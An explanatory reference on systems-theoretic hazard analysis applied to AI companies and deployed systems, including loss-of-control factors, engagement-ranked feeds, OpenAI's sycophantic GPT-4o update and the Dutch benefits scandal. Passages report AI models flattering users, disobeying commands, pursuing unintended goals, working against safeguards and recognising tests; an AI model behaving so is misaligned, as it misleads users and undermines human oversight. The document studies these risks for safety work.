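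The company is a composite. The researchers assembled it from laws and from documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and filled some gaps with assumptions. They do not claim that any real company works this way. They applied three methods to it:

| Method | Question | Main finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) | Is the plan for controlling the system complete and consistent? | Some duties and rules have no named owner |
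| STPA | How could a controller act unsafely? | Staff could make the right decision too late |
| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | How could normal variation in everyday work combine to create a hazard? | Several safeguards could weaken together without any of them failing |

Engineers apply STECA to a concept of operations, an early document describing who will control what. AI companies don't publish one, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from the public record. They listed 21 control relationships and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public documents describe in some detail how agents are monitored and how their code is reviewed, but they are much less clear about who is in charge of the rules.

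Four control actions have no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on what the agent may access
- assessing catastrophic risk and producing the quarterly summaries that California law requires
- pausing or restricting the model if confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator, which the same law requires within 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat

A company may have assigned all of these internally without disclosing it. The researchers still count the lack of disclosure as a finding, particularly for legal duties, which outsiders should be able to verify.

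As the access-control example showed, the documents also don't identify who writes the rules that such mechanisms enforce. If the objective is wrong, this is probably the more serious gap, because a mechanism can work perfectly while enforcing a bad rule.

The documents name an executive-level safety officer who can expand deployment by authorising temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete. Carlucci and colleagues found no named counterpart with the authority to reduce deployment. In their own list, however, the same officer makes "scaling decisions" that include restricting deployment, so the gap looks somewhat narrower. The power to pull back a model already in use remains unassigned. The list also shows no feedback reaching the officer about either kind of decision, so even a conscientious officer might not know when to reverse one.

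The researchers' STPA starts from six things the company could lose: its proprietary information, the integrity of its ethical standards and safety policies, its reputation, its revenue, its legal standing, and human control over its internal systems. An earlier STPA study by Simon Mylius concentrated on the loss of proprietary information. The researchers acknowledge that considering only losses to the company appears to understate the stakes, but they leave harm to society to a higher-level analysis.

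That choice limits what the analysis can reveal about a wrong objective. For example, leadership might set a growth target that staff meet by giving the agent work that harms outsiders. If the harm broke no law or company policy and never became public, the analyst might have no listed loss to connect it to.

One of the study's eight hazards is that safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy. In one unsafe control action linked to this hazard, the oversight team stops the agent too late, after it has produced harmful output. This can happen without a broken part if the team recognises the problem but has to wait for approval, or if the warning is stuck in a queue.

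The researchers used a language model to generate about 250 loss scenarios, checked them, and had a second instance of the model group them into 35 general types. In one type, a controller receives accurate feedback about something that only correlates with what matters. This happened to the developers of the health-care risk score, who had accurate figures on cost but none on illness.

In **FRAM**, the analyst describes work as a set of connected activities and asks what happens when several of them vary in ordinary ways at once. For the coding agent, the activities include setting a task, writing the code, reviewing it, monitoring the agent and maintaining the policies. Over several months, staff might grant exceptions to save time, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and keep the same review process while the volume of code grows. Each decision could be sensible, but they all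 respond to the same pressures and reduce control, so safeguards meant to back each other up would weaken at the same time.

A company's standards can also shift. Agents write code, tests and documentation that staff later use to judge new work. If an agent has a consistent bias, that bias could become part of the company's idea of good code, and the objective would change without anyone deciding to change it.

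FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but the researchers had only published descriptions of how the work is supposed to be done. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately works against its safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues have not confirmed that any of these patterns occur in practice. To make confirmation possible, they suggest that companies publish summary figures, such as the amount of agent-written code relative to reviewers' capacity, and give an auditor the full data in confidence.

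### How people could lose control

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, published in December 2025 by Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, covers AI systems more generally. In their model, people are the controllers, and the process they control contains an AI. Barrett and colleagues went through each part of the control loop and asked how the AI could cause that part to fail. The table lists some of the causes they found.

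| Part of the control loop | How people could lose control |
| --- | --- |
| How people decide what to do (the control algorithm) | Safety constraints are missing, vague or outdated; people depend on the AI too much to switch it off; they relax constraints too early; they react too slowly |
| What people believe about the AI (the process model) | They are wrong about its objective or its abilities; they don't notice that its behaviour has changed in new conditions |
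| The system containing the AI (the controlled process) | The AI pursues only some of the intended goals, ranks them differently or has other goals |
| Commands and feedback | Messages are late, wrong or missing |

Some of these causes would remain even if people understood the AI perfectly. A company might recognise that it should take a system offline but be unwilling to lose the revenue, or be unable to run an essential service without it. Governments and companies might also relax a constraint because there have been no accidents, when they have only been lucky.

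Barrett and colleagues classify a misspecified objective as a problem with people's beliefs. The people in charge think training optimised the AI for one objective when it optimised for a slightly different one, and their tests do not distinguish the two. Leveson and Thomas's handbook would put the same flaw in the AI's control algorithm, but in Barrett and colleagues' analysis the controller is a person. Treating the flaw as a mistaken belief suggests a practical remedy, which is to test cases where the two objectives would lead to different behaviour. For the risk score, those cases would be very ill patients who spend little on care.

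The researchers also list, as a route to losing control, an AI that disobeys a command because it understands the goal better than the person giving the command, even though obeying might have created a hazard. Including this case seems right, since people may be unable to tell such an AI from one pursuing its own goals.

The researchers arrived at these causes by reasoning, had no collection of incidents to test them against, and do not present the list as complete. They demonstrate it on a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses AI to search chat messages for bomb threats. Many of the general causes applied to this example, but the researchers do not show which would be most likely in practice.

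### Is safety a property of the model?

Both studies look for hazards in organisations, while much of AI safety research concentrates on models. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) criticises the first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, for this emphasis. That edition defined safety as "avoiding harmful outputs" and a system as one or more models combined with components such as user interfaces or content filters. Dobbe objects that these definitions leave out users, organisations and working procedures, and therefore also leave out remedies such as training staff or banning a particular use.

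Dobbe also argues that the first edition confuses safety with reliability, two properties that Leveson distinguishes. A system can be safe even with unreliable parts. Aviation, for example, copes with weather forecasts that are sometimes wrong because pilots get new measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe concludes that no model can be safe in isolation, and that something simpler than a general-purpose model may be better for many safety-critical uses.

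The 2026 edition addresses some of this. It defines safety as being unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunctions, without mentioning outputs. It lists STPA as a risk analysis method and discusses organisational problems such as competition between companies and unclear legal liability. Dobbe was an informal reviewer, and Rismani, who led the work on the PHASE guideline, was a core writer. But the edition still defines a system only in terms of models and "other components, such as a chat interface".

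The new definition of safety also leaves out some harms. Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended. If an insurer knowingly chose cost as the risk score's label to save money, sick patients could lose their places without any malfunction, and probably without anything the report would call malicious misuse. The 2026 edition also deliberately limits its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, which the first edition covered. Bengio and colleagues intend it to complement other assessments, which would have to cover the kind of harm in the risk-score case.

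Other recent work suggests that Dobbe's criticism still applies beyond these two reports. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) finds that most safety evaluations test isolated prompts and responses without considering who uses the system or why. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. The reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails. They recommend giving reviewers a model of the system's surroundings, such as a control structure.

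*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases that rely on a developer finding no problems at deployment and don't examine earlier decisions. The choice of objective is one of those decisions. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that what AI companies' frameworks call safety is really security, the enforcement of boundaries the developer drew. If so, a company could follow its framework fully while its system remained unsafe.

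Some experimental evidence also supports looking beyond the model. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice radiology questions. The deployment conditions, such as the evidence supplied with a question, accounted for more of the variation in high-risk errors than the model family did. In one condition, though, the evidence came from people who knew the correct answer, which may have exaggerated the effect. The experiment also included no doctors or patients, so it is stronger evidence for studying the software around a model than for studying a hospital.

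The case for testing models is strong too. A few models underlie products in health care, finance and education, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a fault in one can spread to every application that depends on it. A developer who finds the fault before release protects people in settings that nobody has analysed. A hospital would struggle to find it, because developers keep much of the information about training and internal tests private. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, it gives up most of its control over how others use the model, so testing before release may be its last good chance to prevent harm.

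Some dangers depend heavily on what a model can do. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Analysts could have used a control structure to identify who should make that decision, but not to determine whether the models had the ability. A mismatch between a model's safeguards and its capabilities is also a hazard that analysts cannot identify without measuring those capabilities. Carlucci and colleagues therefore present their methods as a complement to model testing.

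A failed test is usually more informative than a passed one. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, after extra training to sound warm or empathetic, even though their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Models are also increasingly able to recognise when they are being tested. A dangerous result can justify delaying a release regardless of how people plan to use the model, but a good result has to be weighed against that use.

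Much of this is compatible with Dobbe's position. The harder disagreement is over whether to use general-purpose models in safety-critical work at all. A simpler model's objective is easier to state and check, but the risk score was a narrow model with a one-line objective, and its developers still chose the wrong objective.

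## Analysing harms after the fact: three deployed systems

Analysts use STPA before a system has caused harm. Afterwards, they can use CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), a companion method that rests on the same theory of accidents, to explain why the existing controls did not prevent a known loss.

### Working backwards from a loss

MIT-(IC)3's *Cyber Safety* (2015), a set of slides that apply CAST to a case at the retailer TJX, lists the steps of an analysis in order. The analyst defines the system and the hazard, states the requirements that should have prevented the hazard, and draws the control structure. Next, the analyst sets out the events just before the loss, examines the physical system, and moves up the control structure one level at a time, asking why each controller acted as it did. The analyst then looks at how the controllers communicated and how the system changed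 over time, and finally makes recommendations. A software system has few physical parts to examine, so the analyst can start with the model or with the rule the software applied.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* warns against "root cause seduction", the assumption that an accident has one root cause. Investigators who assume this usually stop at an operator's error or a technical fault, fix it, and then have the same accident again. Hindsight bias also misleads investigators, because a warning looks clearer once they know the outcome. Kroll and colleagues advise investigators to assume that people acted in good faith and judged as well as they could with the information they had.

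Safety researchers have used CAST widely to analyse conventional accidents, according to *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019). Its use on AI is newer. *CAST for AI Systems* (2025), a research presentation from Carnegie Mellon University, takes its cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses. It suggests only that CAST "may be" an effective way to learn from such cases.

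The three analyses below are original to this reference. They condense CAST into six points: the intended outcome, what the system optimised or enforced, who chose that, which feedback was missing or ignored, the documented harm, and what people changed. Two of the cases also have published analyses that don't use CAST. OpenAI reviewed its own chatbot update, and Dobbe interpreted the Dutch benefits scandal using the four conditions for control.

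Each case also has a rival explanation, such as discrimination or commercial pressure. The analyst can test it by imagining the case without that cause and asking how much of the harm would remain, as in the diagnostic procedure for unsafe actions.

### Feeds that rank posts by predicted engagement

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts that start conversations among friends and relatives. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expected people to spend less time on the site but to get more out of it.

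Ranking software can't observe whether a conversation was worth having. It predicts how likely a user is to respond to each post and sorts the posts by a weighted total:

score = Σₖ wₖ × P(user does k),

where k is a response, such as a like or a comment, and wₖ is the number of points the company gives it. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report from internal documents that from 2017 Facebook gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a like. The angry face counted as much as the heart. Some invented numbers illustrate the effect.

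| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of an angry reaction | Score if anger earns 5 points | Score if anger earns 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A friend's holiday photo | 20% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| An insulting post about politics | 5% | 10% | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Facebook's own staff chose these weights, which is normal in the industry. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies usually develop recommendation software. The designers think of an improvement, try it on existing data, and then run an A/B test, which compares users given the new version with users who keep the old one on measures such as clicks, time spent or purchases. Users rarely help to set the goal. They influence the result mainly through the behaviour the designers choose to record.

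The missing feedback follows from that process. A teenager who is enjoying a feed and one who wants to stop but can't may produce the same clicks and viewing time. In terms of the four conditions for control, the software can observe engagement but not wellbeing.

Facebook did receive some feedback about the effects of its ranking. According to Merrill and Oremus, its data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. The company reduced the weight on anger and finally set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and their activity did not fall. This is unusually direct evidence about an objective, because the company changed one weight and the harm shrank. The steady activity also suggests that the weight had done little for the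 business.

### Experiments that changed the ranking

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside researchers, compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a feed that shows the newest posts first. Twitter's ranking amplified emotional posts hostile to political opponents, and readers said these posts made them feel worse about those opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking selected. When the researchers re-ranked posts by what users said they wanted, angry and hostile content declined, although the new ranking may have reinforced echo chambers.

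A larger experiment found little effect on political attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more material from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. Their political polarisation and knowledge did not change significantly.

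The result counts against the simple claim that engagement ranking polarises people within a few months. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if a company changed the feed for everyone, because the people writing posts still had a reason to write for the engagement ranking. A chronological feed also has its own objective, since it rewards accounts that post often. Neither experiment measured teenagers' mental health, the main subject of the lawsuits.

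### Court rulings on harmful design

US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs have therefore sued over design features, such as autoplay and "infinite scroll", a feed with no end. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by YouTube and by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman who said her addiction to the platforms began in childhood. The jury awarded $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The judge refused a new trial in June. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and YouTube said it would appeal too.

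New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta had two phases, described in New Mexico Courts' *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). In March, a jury imposed $375 million in civil penalties. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and a "significant contributing cause" of a mental health crisis among the state's teenagers (quoted in Tech Policy Press, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*). The nuisance finding also covered child sexual exploitation. Huamani and Schuettler's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that Biedscheid compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to pollution. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million, show warnings and limit users under 18 in New Mexico to 90 hours a month. Meta said it would appeal.

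Meta then settled with 52 attorneys general in late August, days into another trial. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the cost at up to $17.1 billion. Of this, $12 billion is guaranteed, and most of the rest depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar terms. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Claims by individuals and school districts continue.

### How much the changes reach the objective

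Most of the changes put limits around the engagement objective but leave it in place. *Meta Pays 567 Million Dollars*, a blog essay by rawveg (2026), quotes the New Mexico judgment, which grants "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms". The settlement sets a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, according to *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes* (Kovac, 2026). It also lets teenagers choose a chronological feed but does not make it the default, and it does not address infinite scroll.

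A time limit works like a floor in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, because it stops engagement from taking up a teenager's whole evening. The ranking can still fill the permitted time with the most compelling posts. Whether the limit is enough depends on whether the harm comes from the hours spent or from the posts themselves.

The settlement does improve feedback. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's data, staff and internal documents, and Meta must write a corrective plan if the auditor finds a material weakness. But Meta doesn't have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, also told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. In that case, parents and outside researchers would still lack the data.

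### Is engagement the main cause?

Meta replies that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex" and that no one can link it to a single app. The New Mexico court accepted that the crisis has other causes. IAPP's *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital Superfund site* explains that, under the court's ruling, a company that creates a public nuisance must still deal with the harm it adds, even if the state's teenagers were already unusually vulnerable. The ruling settles who has to pay, but not how much of the crisis would disappear if the feeds changed. Neither the verdict nor the judgment separates the effect of the ranking from the effects of the scroll, the notifications and the visible counts of likes.

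Commercial pressure is a more serious rival explanation. Advertising pays for these platforms, and people who stay longer see more advertisements. But if a charity ran the same feed with the same weights, the insulting political post would still come first, so the objective is enough to produce that harm without a profit motive. Commercial pressure better explains why a company would choose such an objective and keep it after warnings. It also explains features such as infinite scroll, which would hold people's attention even with a harmless ranking.

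The ranking objective therefore explains well which posts people see, and the chronological-feed experiment suggests that it also explains a good part of the time they spend on the platform. The company's broader goal of engagement is a more plausible explanation for depression or addiction in a particular teenager than the ranking formula alone. Engagement explains sexual exploitation less well. Strangers can contact children on a platform however it ranks posts, so age checks and limits on messages matter more.

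### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT, to make the model's personality more intuitive and effective. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's published Model Spec already included instructions not to behave this way.

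OpenAI trains such updates with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI's staff decide how much each signal counts. For this update, they added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. They also changed how the model used memory and recent data.

OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose the reward is

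(1 − w) × P + w × U,

where P is the rating from the main signal, U is how much users like the answer, and w is the weight on users' approval. A candid answer has P = 8 and U = 5. A flattering one has P = 6 and U = 8. The starting weight is 0.1, and two separate changes each add 0.2.

| Version | w | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the update | 0.1 | 7.7 | 6.2 |
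| With either change alone | 0.3 | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| With both changes | 0.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 |

Engineers who tested each change separately would find that the candid answer still scored higher. The numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its real weights.

### The tests passed and the warning overruled

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). Their account and the company's own give a fairly full picture of the information available to the people deciding on the launch.

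| Source of feedback | What it showed before launch |
| --- | --- |
| Tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good results, including on behaviour |
| A/B test with a small share of users | Users preferred the update, and employees said they returned to ChatGPT more often |
| Hands-on testing by expert staff | Some testers thought the model "felt" slightly off |
| Launch test for sycophancy | None existed |

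OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". An investigator should not assume that the testers' unease was an obvious alarm, because the company had several favourable measurements and one apparently vague objection. It is unclear how vague the objection was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

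The favourable measurements were not independent, because training rewarded answers that users liked and the A/B test then measured whether users liked them. Their agreement did not show whether the answers were good for people. Auditing the health-care risk score against cost has the same weakness. A test for sycophancy would have added a separate standard, and it was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

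The update finished rolling out on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published that week, concluded that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead, which is probably a better proxy, though people can also be satisfied for a long time with a chatbot that always agrees with them. In a longer account a few days later, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. This gives the expert testers' judgement some authority, which it lacked in April.

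The rollback was only partial. OpenAI returned users to a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version was one of those updates, and the company kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier versions.

GPT-5 became the new default model in August. It validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it could not detect harmful patterns across a long conversation. Some users complained that it was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of raising daily active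 users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Flattery and crises need separate explanations

The documented effect of the April update was a few days of flattery and bad encouragement on a very large scale. Reports of more serious harm cover a longer period. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. An update that lasted less than a week can't account for a pattern that ran through the spring and summer, so an analyst should treat these cases as possible effects of ChatGPT's wider development.

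Even there, the cause is hard to establish. Vulnerable people may seek out long conversations because they are already unwell. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but heavy use could be either a cause or a result of those outcomes. In October 2026, eight US states sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that many of the claims resemble those against Meta. No court had ruled on these allegations when the suits were filed.

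The objective is a strong explanation for the flattery itself, because the model would have flattered users more precisely if it had perfect information about what they would like. Some doubt remains because OpenAI called its account an early assessment and published no experiment that removed one change at a time. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

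Commercial pressure acts at another level of the control structure. By April 2025, how often people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure for the product team, and the update did well on it. Without that pressure, the company might have listened to its testers and withheld the update, but the trained model would have been just as sycophantic. An investigator who wants to prevent the next case would have to address both the reward signal and the commercial pressure, since improving the signal does not help if the company selects among candidate models by how often people return.

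### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government helps working parents pay for childcare. The tax authority pays the benefit in advance, then checks whether the family was entitled to it. The aim was to support those parents while preventing fraud.

In practice, the authority treated the benefit as all or nothing for years. A family that received €9,000 and could not document €200 of its own contribution to the childcare bill could have to return the whole €9,000, whereas a proportionate rule would have taken back an amount related to the €200. The authority also used software that learned to score applications by their risk of being incorrect, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores.

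Many controllers shared responsibility for this, and no single programmer or official chose the objective. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, the tax authority, parliament and the administrative courts. Parliament had passed strict legislation that made too little allowance for hardship, and the courts had upheld the strict reading for years.

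Dobbe argues that the system acted on illegitimate inputs, contained no representation of the consequences for citizens, and had no safeguards. In terms of the four conditions for control, these are failures of the observability, model and goal conditions. Dobbe would have required proper legal protection for people who disagreed with a decision.

The reading is persuasive on goals and consequences, but observability fits less well, because an illegitimate input is different from a missing one. A person's nationality may be accurate information even if the authority had no right to use it. The action condition was also met, since the authority had ample power to stop payments and collect debts, while the parents had too little power to resist.

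Dobbe also introduces the childcare case through SyRI, a separate Dutch instrument for detecting fraud by linking government data. A court in The Hague ruled the SyRI legislation unlawful in 2020 because it violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The ruling is evidence about Dutch fraud detection methods in general, not a judgment on the childcare software.

### Ignored warnings and the harm to families

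The authority received feedback well before the scandal became national news. In 2017, the National Ombudsman published a report on 232 parents whose benefits the authority had stopped, and recommended compensation. An in-house lawyer, Sandra Palmen, advised the same year that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate parents, but managers did not follow her advice. At the lowest level, feedback was missing. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) reports that the officials who reviewed high-risk applications received no explanation of the score, so they had little basis for disagreeing with it.

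According to Dobbe, the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many went deeply into debt, and some had to sell their homes or cars. Dobbe also cites divorces and suicides.

The enforced rule changed most directly in October 2019, when the Council of State, the highest administrative court, decided that the authority could recover benefits in proportion to the error. The legislation had not changed, so the courts and the authority could have read it more leniently all along. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. It offered €30,000 to each wronged parent, although settling the claims took years. Later in 2021, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

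### Discrimination or the repayment rule?

Discrimination is the best-known rival explanation, and the evidence for it is strong. In 2020 the data protection authority found that the tax authority had unlawfully used nationality as an indicator in its risk software and in searches for organised fraud. Dobbe concludes that the algorithms discriminated by ethnicity and income.

Discrimination explains much about which families suffered, but the severity of the harm owed much to the repayment rule. If the tax authority had removed nationality and every proxy for it, Dutch citizens and foreigners would have faced the same risk of selection. That would have been a large improvement for the people the software had singled out, but each family selected for a small mistake would still have had to repay the full benefit. If the authority had kept the discriminatory selection but asked only for the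 amount in dispute, officials would still have treated foreigners unlawfully, but far fewer families would have lost their homes.

Better data would have helped only in part. Perfect information about fraud would have prevented the false accusations, if officials had used it. But the authority in effect used errors as a proxy for fraud, and even perfect data on errors would not have let it distinguish a parent who lost a receipt from a criminal who invented a child, since both could have an incorrect application.

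Political pressure played the part here that commercial pressure played in the other cases. After the press exposed benefit fraud by a Bulgarian gang in 2013, politicians demanded a tougher approach. This explains why officials pursued recovery so hard, and perhaps why they discounted complaints. Staff shortages may have slowed appeals, but more staff applying the same rule would have reached the same decisions faster.

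The learned risk model's objective explains only a limited share of the harm. Officials also investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to groups of their customers, which did not require a risk score for each family. The wider system's objective was to recover every euro paid on an incorrect application, and this explains far more of the harm. If the authority had fixed only its software, different parents would have gone through the same recovery process.

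## How well the method finds hazards

According to Leveson and Thomas, in every comparison with fault trees, FMEA and similar methods, STPA found all the causal scenarios that the older methods found, plus many more, often involving software or no failure. They also say that it took much less time and money. In some comparisons the system had already had an accident that the analysts didn't know about, and only STPA found the cause.

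These would be impressive results, but they come from a handbook by Leveson, who created the method, and Thomas, who helped develop it. The handbook leaves out most references by design and supports these claims only with a footnote to presentations at MIT's workshops on STPA. Counting hazards can show that STPA finds more than another method, but showing that it finds everything the other method finds requires matching the two lists item by item. A method could also be very good at finding missing feedback and still overlook a wrong objective.

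### An experiment with 21 students

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015), Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe the first controlled comparison of STPA, fault trees and FMEA that they knew of. They had not invented any of the three methods, but someone in their research group at the University of Stuttgart was building software to support STPA.

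The participants were 21 students with little experience of safety analysis, most of them on a master's course in information technology. The researchers split them at random into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, applying each to a different system: a train's doors, a car's anti-lock brakes, and the equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision. For each task, the group had two hours of training and then up to two hours to write safety requirements for the system's software and merge them into one list.

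| Method | Average share of all requirements reported | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced the most requirements, and the difference from each of the other two methods was statistically significant. The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

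The experiment can't confirm that STPA finds everything the older methods find. The shares in the first column add up to 100%, so the researchers must have pooled the requirements and calculated what share came from each method. These shares show which method's groups reported the most requirements, but not how many of the FMEA groups' requirements the STPA groups also reported.

The second column covers types of requirement, such as those dealing with missing inputs, wrong outputs or missing feedback. The STPA groups missed about three in ten of these types. The types came partly from Leveson's own list of control flaws, which if anything should have favoured STPA.

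The experiment also contradicts the claim that STPA takes less time, at least for beginners. The STPA groups reported 36% more requirements than the FMEA groups but worked 23% longer, so they reported only about 10% more per minute. They may have needed even more time, since their average was close to the two-hour limit.

Each group submitted one list per task, so the comparison is based on nine lists. Counting requirements also gives a trivial one the same weight as a vital one. Finally, nobody disputes the purpose of any of the three systems. Students could assume that anti-lock brakes should stop the wheels from locking without hurting their results, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether STPA helps people question an objective.

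### Comparisons from nuclear power and medicine

Engineers outside Leveson's group have tended to recommend STPA as one method among several. Turner, Wheeler and colleagues assessed five methods in *Assessment of Hazard Analysis Methods for Nuclear Power Cyber Security*. The Electric Power Research Institute, a US industry body, had earlier compared these methods for digital control equipment. Turner, Wheeler and colleagues valued STPA for showing how several interactions between controllers and processes can affect a system. But they found it tedious to work through every control action in a complex plant, and noted that STPA is not meant to explain how individual components fail.

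In the same paper, a fault tree of one plant's circulating water system revealed eight pairs of digital faults, and each pair could disable the system without any human error or broken hardware. STPA has no procedure for calculating such minimal combinations. Turner and colleagues therefore suggest using a fault tree to narrow the scope of an STPA, and FMEA to examine the critical components more closely.

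In a 2014 review, VTT, a Finnish research institute, concludes that STPA should "theoretically" find the hazards that FMEA and HAZOP find, as well as others. In HAZOP (a hazard and operability study), a team combines guide words such as "more" or "late" with each feature of a process and asks what would happen. VTT bases its conclusion on the scope of each method, not on a count of hazards.

VTT's report also includes an STPA of a nuclear reactor. One unsafe control action is that the operator does not close a steam valve after a steam generator tube bursts. The possible reasons include a frozen screen, conflicting indicators, and pressure on the operator not to shut the reactor down, since an unnecessary shutdown costs money. That pressure comes close to a wrong objective. The analysis lists it only as a reason for the operator's behaviour, but an analyst could trace it up the control structure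 to managers who reward uninterrupted production.

Some teams use different methods to look for different kinds of hazard. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed a two-armed robot that holds patients with limited upper-body strength in position for a breast X-ray. They used SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer systems, to look for technical and procedural deviations, and STPA to look for unsafe actions by the people involved. Many of the hazards came from premature or badly timed actions, or from people misreading what the robot was doing.

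Because the study used each method for a different job, it can't show which one finds more hazards. SHARD's guide words are omission, commission, early, late and (wrong) value, which cover much the same ground as STPA's types of unsafe control action. The larger difference is that SHARD applies them to the information passing between parts of a system, while STPA examines each controller's decisions. If the people who choose an objective send no data to the system while it runs, an analyst using SHARD could easily leave them out.

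### Google's experience

Google first used STPA in 2020 and has since applied it to software with no physical parts. Google reported in 2024 that its analyses of some of its most complex systems, each taking engineer-weeks, found hundreds of scenarios before any led to an outage.

The account's main example is a 2021 outage. One of Google's programs reduces a service's quota, its allotment of computing resources, if the service consistently uses less than it has. The program received a figure that badly understated how much a critical service was using, so it calculated a quota far below what the service needed. The program waited several weeks before making the cut so that someone could step in, but nobody had set it up to notify anyone. When the cut took effect, it caused a significant outage.

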